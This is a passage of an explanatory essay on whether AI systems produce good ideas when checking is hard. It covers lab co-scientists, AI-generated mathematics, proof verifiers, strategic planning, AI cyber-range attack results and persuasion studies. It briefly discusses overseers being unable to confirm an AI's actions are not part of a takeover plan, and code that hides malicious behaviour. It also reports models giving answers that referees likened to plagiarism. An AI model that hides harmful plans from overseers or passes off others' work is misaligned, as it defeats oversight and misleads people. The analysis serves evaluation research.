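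The result looks less remarkable given a study that the team published in 2023, which the co-scientist had among its materials. The study's title already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the capsids can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore had to go from tails inside the cell to a wider choice of tails. It may have done this by reasoning well, or by overlooking the assumption that had held the researchers back.

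Penadés accepts that all the pieces were already in print, but he answers the criticism by saying that they were in different places and the system put them together. This is a reasonable defence, since connecting scattered findings is a large part of scientific work, and his own team had the same papers and took years. But much of that time went into experiments, which the team would still have had to do if the co-scientist's hypothesis had come first. Comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years therefore compares the time needed to think of an answer with the time needed to establish it.

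In Boden's terms, the hypothesis is a new combination of familiar ideas. It is also the best evidence here that the ranking can work. If the final five included the right hypothesis, a random ordering would have put it first one time in five. But one case is limited evidence, and the test is hard to repeat because it requires an important result that a team has confirmed but not published.

### Learning from the experiment

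In these three projects, the co-scientist mainly proposed what to test. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, keeps working after the first results come back. *Nature* published the Robin paper alongside Google's. Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and it also uses a language model to rank candidates by comparing them in pairs.

FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear debris and listed drugs that might do this. People then tested some of the drugs on retinal cells. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment to find out why one drug had worked, and used the findings to choose the next drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which is used to treat glaucoma in Japan, helped the cells clear more debris. According to Nature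 Asia, no one had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. Like the leukaemia candidates, it still needs preclinical and clinical tests.

Robin works like a very slow version of evolutionary code search. Real measurements, rather than a model's assessment, determine what it tries next, though only over a few rounds. A misread experiment could misdirect the next round, but Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's data analysis. The magazine also says that systems like these need more automated laboratories and more negative results. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the literature a model learns from contains far more about what worked than about what didn't.

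### Eight drugs instead of two million programs

The laboratory projects tested far fewer candidates than code search does. Smith's figure for ShinkaEvolve is for the results that needed the fewest candidates.

| Project | Candidates tested | What one test involves |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, one large experiment | About 2,000,000 programs | At most 20 minutes on one processor |
| ShinkaEvolve | As few as 150 programs | Running a program, which may contain a search of its own |
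| Co-scientist, leukaemia | 8 drugs | Growing cells with several doses of the drug |
| Co-scientist, liver fibrosis | Drugs against 3 targets | Treating liver organoids and measuring the scarring |
| Co-scientist, cf-PICIs | 1 hypothesis, and later some of the other 4 | Years of experiments, already complete for the first |

FunSearch processed about 12 programs a second, at less than a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, two million programs would take about two days and cost less than $2,000. Suppose instead that each test of a drug on cells takes three days and costs $50, and that a laboratory can run 1,000 tests at once. Two million tests would then take more than 16 years and cost $100 million.

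But how much the co-scientist helps depends on the question. With the same equipment, a laboratory could test all 2,300 approved drugs on a line of leukaemia cells in nine days, so it would hardly need the co-scientist to choose among them. Testing every pair of drugs, about 2.6 million in all, would take almost 22 years. A good ranking therefore helps much more with combination therapies, which Google's *Nature* paper includes. Hypotheses about mechanisms are even harder to test this way, because each one needs its own experiment and robots can't simply work through a list.

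When tests are scarce, the order of the candidates matters. Suppose a system has 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are true, and the laboratory can test 5. If the laboratory picks them at random, it has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one that is true. If it tests the system's top five and each has a 30 per cent chance of being true, its chance rises to about 83 per cent. If the laboratory could test all 100, it would find every true one, and the ranking would affect only the order in which it found them.

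When verification is slow, success therefore depends less on the verifier and more on the judgement of the generator and the people who use it. It is less clear whether elaborate procedures improve that judgement. Smith built an agent that follows the scientific method. It states a hypothesis, predicts a numerical result, writes a program, tests it and then has to explain any difference from the prediction. The task was to find the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind, and a computer could score every attempt. The agent's program scored an average of 0.842 over 132 proteins, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

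Smith then tested whether the procedure was responsible by comparing ten variants of the system, each using different parts of the procedure, to independent sampling from the same model. This simple method had also done well against ShinkaEvolve. Seven variants did no better than sampling. The complete system did worse, although it used seven to eight times as many tokens. On new data, the best programs from the two approaches scored within 0.002 of each other. Smith concludes that such agents mainly sample and recombine what the model learned in training, and that selection accounts for the rest of their results.

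If that is right, the co-scientist's debates may add less than they seem to, and its results would be due mostly to Gemini's knowledge of the literature and to the experiments. But this is a single researcher's preprint, and its main result is about one kind of task, where independent sampling does well because a program can easily pick the best answer. In a laboratory, independent sampling would produce many untested ideas, and someone would still have to choose among them. Smith also expects repeated rounds to be more useful when the feedback comes from real experiments, as it does for Robin.

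A success after a few tests is stronger evidence that the generator proposes good candidates than a success after millions, because a few blind guesses would probably include no good candidate for even a perfect filter to find.

These results depended partly on people. Specialists chose which leukaemia drugs to test, Peltz decided to look at epigenetic changes, and Penadés's team had already published most of what the co-scientist needed. Google also chose which projects to publicise, and a few impressive successes would be less surprising if they were the best of a few hundred attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) has now made the co-scientist available to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, so outsiders can start to count its failures too.

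## Do AI systems produce good new ideas where nothing checks them automatically?

A model can be trained by checking its answers against a key, but there is no key when someone later gives it a new competition problem. Checking an answer then can take about as much work as solving the problem again. Models trained this way still do better on new problems, so they must have learned something that works without the key. How far this ability extends is less clear.

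### What training might teach

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The blogger yegonkim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, suggests that this reasoning is a search guided by an internal verifier that the model has learned. A model that detects a mistake partway through and goes back will reach the right answer more often, so training that rewards right answers also strengthens its ability to detect mistakes. Breaking a problem into parts can also help, because some parts may be easy to check even if the whole is not. For example, a model that has only a vague description of the software someone wants can write and run its own tests.

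This account is plausible, but yegonkim supports it with argument, not experiments. It also depends on how well the model judges its own drafts in the new field. Suppose 20 per cent of its drafts are right. If it rejects 80 per cent of the wrong drafts and 10 per cent of the right ones, and starts again after each rejection, its final answer will be right 53 per cent of the time. If it rejects half of all drafts regardless of quality, the figure stays at 20 per cent. A model could therefore keep backtracking in an unfamiliar field and gain nothing, or do worse if it had learned to reject good ideas that are unusual.

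### Mathematicians as the verifier

Proofs in ordinary prose are a natural first test, since a person has to read them to check them. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a method for finding the lowest point of a function by stepping downhill, with each step depending partly on the steps before it. His method is usually faster than following the slope alone, but for 42 years nobody could prove that it always converges instead of overshooting and swinging back and forth forever.

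Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, tried the problem with ChatGPT in October 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and looked useful. "I had to play the role of the verifier," said Ryu, who kept those steps and put them into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof a few days later.

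The procedure resembles FunSearch with Ryu in place of the evaluator, but he could check far fewer attempts, so ChatGPT's suggestions had to be far better on average than FunSearch's. Ryu could also recognise a good idea in a failed proof, which a pass-or-fail check would have missed. He doesn't think the final proof was especially creative, though he considers it good enough for a top optimisation journal. He later took a job at OpenAI.

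The model may have contributed more in a project by Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues. They gave Google's systems a simple case of a problem in algebraic geometry. The systems produced a correct proof. It revealed a structure the mathematicians hadn't noticed, which showed them how to approach the general case. They sketched that argument and had the model fill in the details. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that he isn't sure whether the idea belongs to his team or to the model.

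Both stories are successes that people chose to report. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was a fairer test, because mathematicians fixed ten research-level questions in advance. They had solved the questions in their own work but had not published the answers, and entrants had a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them, and that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review. AI systems solved more than half, although some had human help.

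The second batch of ten questions was a more formal benchmark, with experts refereeing answers from four systems. According to the summary in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), at least seven problems received at least one passing answer. On three problems, the AI argument differed from the known solution, so the systems weren't just reconstructing the organisers' work. But several answers gave so little credit for other people's results that the referees would have called it plagiarism in a human submission.

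First Proof is good evidence that skill can carry over from problems with an answer key to proofs that only an expert can judge. But the two kinds of task are similar, because a proof is still either right or wrong, and a model can check each step against rules it has practised many times. Companies also don't disclose all their training data, which may include proofs that experts or computers have graded.

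### Conjectures chosen at random

Jenne and colleagues tested models on ordinary open questions that nobody had picked for their suitability. They took 200 recent mathematics preprints at random and chose one conjecture from each. They gave a GPT model the conjecture and the paper and told it to prove or refute the conjecture, without any mathematical hints. If it reported failure, a stronger model tried, and then a third, each with the earlier attempts to build on. A typical first attempt cost about a dollar.

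The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and left 75 conjectures unresolved. A fresh copy of the same model accepted about 105 of the 125 proposed answers (84 per cent). No expert checked them, so the number of correct answers is probably lower.

Many of the counterexamples were also less interesting than one would expect from their number. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The people who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and forgotten to say so. Jenne and colleagues had a model rate how original the counterexamples were. Of those that passed review in the first two rounds, about 60 per cent were standard examples that any specialist would try, and the rest were routine variations on them. The few from the third round typically required a less obvious choice. The models also introduced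 very few definitions of their own, which is an imperfect sign that they were working with existing concepts.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used a stricter test and got much lower figures. Seven AI agents had to write Lean proofs for 40 problems that had been open until 2026. Without internet access, the best agent solved 7, and most of the agents' successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. With internet access, agents solved up to 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution.

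The two experiments are hard to compare. A recent conjecture may be open only because nobody has spent much time on it, while many of the problems in OpenFrontiers had resisted serious effort. Yao and colleagues also gave no credit for a good idea that the agent couldn't turn into a complete Lean proof. And they excluded problems that a model's own family had already solved, which removed some of the problems it was most likely to solve. According to the published solutions, an AI system supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems in their larger collection, all of which were resolved in 2026. So AI systems can solve hard open problems, but an agent with a limited budget usually fails on a problem it didn't choose.

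### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the model did not need the thousands of scored attempts that AlphaEvolve makes on each problem, although it may have run its own checks while it worked.

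Lean proofs accompany about 42 per cent of the main results, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for ten results the company had released in August, the model found the arguments first, people then prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model translated them into Lean last. The model also used Lean late in its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It spent about 88 hours on the solution and then 17 on formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If these accounts are right, the model found the ideas without Lean's help. This is better evidence for transfer than a search in which Lean corrected every step, though the model may have trained on Lean proofs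 beforehand.

For results with a Lean proof, the remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the paper's claim. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the manuscript's. A Lean file may also cover only part of a result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 38 families from the October release, and it initially classified five as having Lean proofs only for a companion result or supporting steps.

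Even careful people make mistakes of this kind. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

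More than half of the October results had no Lean proof at publication, so someone has to read the whole argument to check them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

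Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but experts haven't read them all, so this doesn't show that the error rate is low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the manuscripts AI garbage. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem the model is bad at.

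Later claims are even harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One, a disproof of a widely believed hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be, came with a Lean proof, which a computer can check, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Another, perhaps produced by the same model, was a 1,147-page proof about the quantum field theories that underlie particle physics. OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists check it, which may take a long time.

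Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list hadn't known about. The 2026 manuscripts go well beyond this. Some of them answer questions so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians suspect the model also came up with the questions. OpenAI has not commented. If the mathematicians are right, the model has shown some taste in choosing what to work on, which Lean doesn't measure.

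The research organisation Epoch AI has made some open problems machine-checkable. Its FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, states each conjecture in Lean, and a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Epoch AI chose this format because most open problems ask for a general proof rather than an object, such as a packing, that a program can measure. A high score would show that AI can do original mathematics, but it would be weaker evidence about work that only people can judge, because Lean checks every final answer automatically.

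### Can a model do the checking?

If a model could reliably recognise bad ideas, it could serve as the missing verifier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on proofs, without giving the model reference solutions or the proof checker Lean. In the paper's system, OSVerify, one part reads the proof as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces, and lists everything that might be wrong. A second part judges separately whether each suspected error is real and serious. The system rejects the proof if it confirms at least one such error.

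The split exists because judging a particular objection is easier than judging an entire proof. Nie and colleagues measured how well the same small model told good from bad in each task on research-level problems. It scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on individual objections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

What matters to an expert is how many proofs she has to read for each correct one she finds. If a share p of all proofs are correct, and the filter rejects a share r of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, then

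proofs to read per correct proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

If one proof in 100 is correct, the expert has to read 100 proofs for each correct one without a filter. Asking the small model for repeated verdicts and counting the votes rejected about 36 per cent of the wrong research-level proofs while losing at most 5 per cent of the correct ones, so she would have to read up to 68. OSVerify rejected 58 per cent, which reduces the number to about 45. The improvement is useful, but the filter is still far less reliable than the automatic verifier for cap sets, which never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one.

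Stronger models find subtler errors. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to check eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's own review had missed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. The same notes describe a manuscript containing GPT-6 Pro's proof of a conjecture in representation theory. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof again.

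This example weakens the idea that backtracking alone will make up for a missing check, because the models that approved the repaired proof were excellent at mathematics and still missed a fatal flaw. It also shows that the way people organise a model's criticism can matter a lot, so AI may be able to recognise flaws that a self-review missed.

### Research without a right answer

In machine-learning research, nobody can prove that an experiment was worth doing or that a conclusion is interesting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

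Two cases can't establish a rate, and authors may judge work that differs from their own too harshly. Still, the pattern fits verifier's law, because a computer can check whether code runs but there is no comparable test for judging what the results mean. The outcome counts against the view that skill at checkable work automatically brings good research judgement.

Larger studies have looked at ideas alone. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 specialists in language processing to write research proposals, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Other specialists rated the proposals without knowing who wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, though the AI proposals seemed slightly less feasible. When the system generated 4,000 ideas on a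 topic, only about 200 were distinct, so generating more soon stopped helping.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas, which were assigned at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

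Both studies used models that are now old, so the comparison between people and AI may well have changed. The drop in scores is the more lasting finding because it concerns the judges. Experienced researchers read detailed proposals in their own field and still overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. Generating thousands of proposals and keeping the ones such readers liked best would make this error worse, as in the earlier example of a flawed evaluator.

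### Training on one task and testing on another

The evidence so far comes from comparing finished models, whose training included many things. An experiment that changes only the training gives clearer evidence about transfer.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had not carried them over to other fields. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other fields, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. The training method therefore matters as well as the subject. But most of the other tasks, such as coding and science questions, also had answers that a program could check.

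In a small test closer to the question, Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the part of OSVerify that judges suspected errors, with labels based on problems that had reference answers. The trained model then judged proofs of new problems without any reference.

Other researchers have tried to extend training-time verification to tasks with no single right answer by rewarding the model according to a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. A second model checks each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical advice, and compared it with having the second model give one overall mark. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did it for research plans. A model extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the model being trained graded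 that model's plans against the rubrics.

| Experiment | What the model was tested on | Who graded the test | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Wrong proofs of competition problems | Known solutions | Rejected 90% instead of 70% |
| Nie and colleagues | Wrong proofs of research-level problems | Known solutions | Rejected 62% instead of 58% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medical questions | A model with rubrics written by doctors | Up to about 30% better than training with one overall mark |
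| Goel and colleagues | Plans for machine-learning research | Human experts | Experts preferred the new plans for 70% of goals |
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans, including medical ones | A panel of other models | 12 to 22% better |

In the first two rows, the system could reject at most about 5 per cent of the correct proofs. The gain on competition problems was more than four times the gain on research-level problems, so the skill carried over only weakly. This was a single experiment with a small model, and the research-level problems may leave less room for improvement.

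The medical result shows that rubrics make better rewards than a vague overall impression. It is weaker evidence about whether the advice would help patients, because the test also used rubrics applied by a model. The human experts' 70 per cent preference, compared with about 50 per cent if there were no effect, is stronger evidence because the experts were not part of the training.

Someone still has to know what a good answer looks like to write a rubric. Goel and colleagues could take theirs from papers on completed research, and the experts approved of 84 per cent of the items. Plans that resemble successful past work score well on such a rubric, but an approach that nobody had considered might score badly. The experts also judged the plans before anyone had carried them out, and at that stage the reviewers in the earlier study had preferred AI ideas that turned out worse in practice.

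## Which parts of strategic conflict can be checked?

Research plans are hard to grade before anyone carries them out, but usually nobody is trying to make the research fail. A plan for a war, an election campaign or a hostile takeover has to succeed against people who want to stop it. Such a plan does badly on all five properties that Wei thinks make a task easy to verify.

### A strategic plan and the five properties

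There is often no objective answer to whether a strategy succeeded, because it depends on which goal one counts. In January 1968, North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in South Vietnam during the Tet holiday. They suffered enormous losses, soon gave up almost everything they had captured, and didn't set off the popular uprising they had hoped for. But the offensive also convinced many Americans that victory was far away, and two months later President Johnson cut back the bombing of the North and announced that he would not stand for re-election.

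American commanders in the same war tried to measure progress by counting enemy dead. The count was quick and easy to compare, but it was only a proxy. Officers had reasons to inflate it, and a high count did not bring the end of the war closer.

A strategy's results can also take decades to appear. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued that the United States should contain the Soviet Union, and that Soviet power would eventually break up or mellow. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. By then nine presidents had followed or changed the policy, so it is unclear whose version the result tested.

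A verifier should also be able to check many candidates at once, but the Allies couldn't land the same army in Normandy and Calais on the same day and compare the results. A failed landing would have shown the Germans what to expect next time, so a second attempt would have been a different test. FunSearch, by contrast, worked on the same problem in all 140 runs it needed to find four record cap sets.

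Luck makes the outcome of a campaign less reliable evidence about the strategy behind it. In September 1862 the Confederate general Robert E. Lee invaded Maryland and divided his army into several parts. Union soldiers found a copy of his orders in a field. The Union army moved against him, and he retreated to Virginia after the battle of Antietam. This outcome is poor evidence about whether dividing the army was a good idea, because Lee might have done much better if nobody had lost the orders.

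Finally, nobody can measure how well an untried plan would have worked. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy's advisers discussed an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. At a conference in Havana thirty years later, a Soviet general revealed that Soviet forces on the island had had tactical nuclear weapons. An invasion now looked much more dangerous than it had to some of Kennedy's advisers, but this is still a judgement about what would have happened.

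Conflicts that consist of many small, similar encounters do better on these properties than others, so they are fairly easy to check. A political campaign can send two versions of a message to 100,000 people each and count the donations within a day. A fraudster can run the same kind of test with fake invoices. AI systems could improve at these contests much as AlphaEvolve improves a packing. Large conflicts between a few alert opponents are much harder to check.

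### Checking a plan against every reply

There is also a logical difference between a mathematical construction and a plan. To check a cap set, a program inspects one object. To check a plan completely, it has to consider everything the opponent could do:

- A cap set is good if it passes the check.
- A plan is good if, for every reply the opponent can make, the plan succeeds against that reply.

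Take a game with only two moves. An attacker divides an army among several mountain passes. The defender sees this and divides ten identical battalions among the same passes. A program can instantly work out who wins for any pair of choices. To confirm that one particular attack always wins, the program may have to try every possible defence:

| Mountain passes | Possible defences | Time at 1,000 checks a second |
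|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001 | 1 second |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | 5.6 hours |

A critic can often refute a bad plan of attack quickly, because one successful defence is enough to show that it can fail. Supporters of a good plan have no equally short way to prove that it will work.

The number of possibilities grows even faster when the game continues, because the plan then has to include an answer to each reply. If the opponent has 30 options at every turn, about as many as in chess, a plan for ten turns has to cover about 590 trillion different sequences of replies.

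Computer scientists have proved that some games have this difficulty. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so they study a generalized version on n × n boards. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to determine which side can force a win grows exponentially with the size of the board. John Michael Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983, under a common version of the rules. In 1984 John Reif showed that hiding part of the position can make such problems even harder. By comparison, doubling the size of a proposed cap set only makes checking it take about four times as much work.

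However, a condition on every reply is sometimes easy to check. In one version of the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more matches from either of two piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the piles start equal, the second player can always win by copying each move in the other pile. This works against every possible reply, even with a million matches in each pile, and the proof takes one sentence. Such proofs need fixed rules and a convenient structure. In a real conflict, nobody has a complete list of the opponent's options, and some of the best replies are ones the planner has never thought of.

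Computers play chess and Go far better than people despite the complexity results, although nobody has worked out perfect play for either game. A program can become very strong through self-play, learning from who won each game without checking every possible reply. A human planner doesn't need a guarantee either, only a good chance of beating a particular opponent. But estimating that chance requires knowing how the opponent is likely to respond, which opponents try to hide.

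### Is checking easier than planning?

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a plan isn't necessarily easier than inventing it. He thinks people assume otherwise because of NP, a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But the class includes only problems with easily checked solutions, so we can't infer from this that checking is easier for other problems.

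Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing such a program is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters objected that this compares an easy case with the hardest ones. Someone who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously does, or for a proof, and reject anything else. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, you can ask for a taller one.

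Military planners do something similar when they insist on a large margin, such as three times as many soldiers as the defender. But this excludes many creative plans. Germany's attack through the Ardennes depended on the Allies not understanding it in time, and a cautious superior could reasonably have rejected it.

Wentworth replied that the method also works badly against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the person checking. He thinks reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because a reviewer is allowed to miss some mistakes. Similarly, writing a secure program is easier than confirming that somebody else's has no security holes.

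The commenter who had used the pile of sand accepted that finding a hole can be very hard, but argued that confirming one is usually easy once someone points it out, so AI systems could help people check work by looking for flaws. As evidence, the commenter mentioned a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and said that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they heard an explanation. Wentworth answered that people would not usually notice the cases where this fails. The commenter suggested testing the question on software, where someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

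This kind of criticism would help a strategist too, but it wouldn't be a complete check. Suppose a plan has ten serious weaknesses, and a team of critics has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The team will find all ten only 35 per cent of the time. The opponent would still have to find a weakness that the critics missed, but would have a strong reason to look. Critics of a war plan also can't usually settle an argument with a demonstration, as programmers can.

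Checking is hard for defenders as well. According to one of the comments, deciding whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE than to NP. PSPACE includes working out who can win many games of limited length, and computer scientists generally believe that it contains much harder problems than NP. So the people watching an AI system might be unable to confirm that its actions were harmless, just as the system might be unable to confirm that its hostile plan would work.

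### Expensive checks and impossible ones

Tasks can be hard to check for quite different reasons, and more money or patience solves only some of them.

| Why the check is hard | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Each test is expensive | Whether a new supply system can support 100,000 soldiers | Paying for large exercises |
| The answer comes late | Whether sanctions will weaken a government within five years | Waiting, or trying the same method on past cases |
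| Testing the plan uses it up | Whether a particular general will fall for a particular trick | Trying a similar trick on other people |
| The answer depends on a choice nobody made | Whether an air strike on Cuba would have been better than a blockade | Comparison with similar crises |
| People disagree about the goal | Whether the Tet offensive succeeded | Agreeing on the goal beforehand |

An AI company could turn expensive or slow tests into training data if it spent enough. For instance, it could ask a model for thousands of predictions about the next six months, then reward the model for those that proved accurate. Progress on such tasks would be slower than on mathematics, but there is no reason to expect it to stop.

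The other three difficulties can't be removed this way. If a planner tests a deception on the general it is meant for, the general either falls for it too early or becomes suspicious. Testing it on somebody else avoids this problem, but then the planner has to guess how similar the two people are. Records of earlier conflicts have the same weakness, because each conflict involved different people with different information.

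### Dividing strategy into parts

Planners can check a strategy in parts. The Allies couldn't rehearse the invasion of Normandy against the real defenders, but they tested many parts of the plan. Months before the landing, British soldiers swam ashore at night to collect sand so that engineers could find out whether the beach would support tanks. The Allies could also check part of their deception while it was in progress, by reading secret German messages to see whether the Germans believed the main attack would come near Calais.

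If most of a strategy is made up of parts like these, an AI system could learn each part where a verifier exists and then combine them. Computer intrusion, persuasion and forecasting would all be useful in a conflict, and researchers have recently measured how well AI systems do at each.

### Computer intrusion

An intrusion is fairly easy to check, because the attacker either gains control of a computer or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a company network and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models' performance rose steadily each time the computing budget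 was multiplied, and it showed no sign of a limit.

The company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

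AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the models are clearly improving, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation.

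These tests start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and nobody defends the network. The model also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks, only that it can attack small, weakly defended ones by itself.

The lack of defenders matters a lot when a model succeeds only some of the time. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance and the attacker can try ten times without consequences, the chance of at least one success is 97 per cent. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they fix the vulnerability, the chance stays at 30 per cent. A test range with no defenders measures technical skill and persistence but leaves out most of what makes an intrusion a conflict.

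It is also hard to know why a model gets stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step, or may be unable to sustain planning and execution over a long attack. The second explanation would be more relevant to strategy, but the results don't distinguish between the two. AISI is now developing ranges with active defences, which should provide better evidence.

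### Persuasion

Researchers can check persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

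To find people who could win, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000, held a four-round tournament to identify the most persuasive members of the public, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Persuader | Increase in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
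| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
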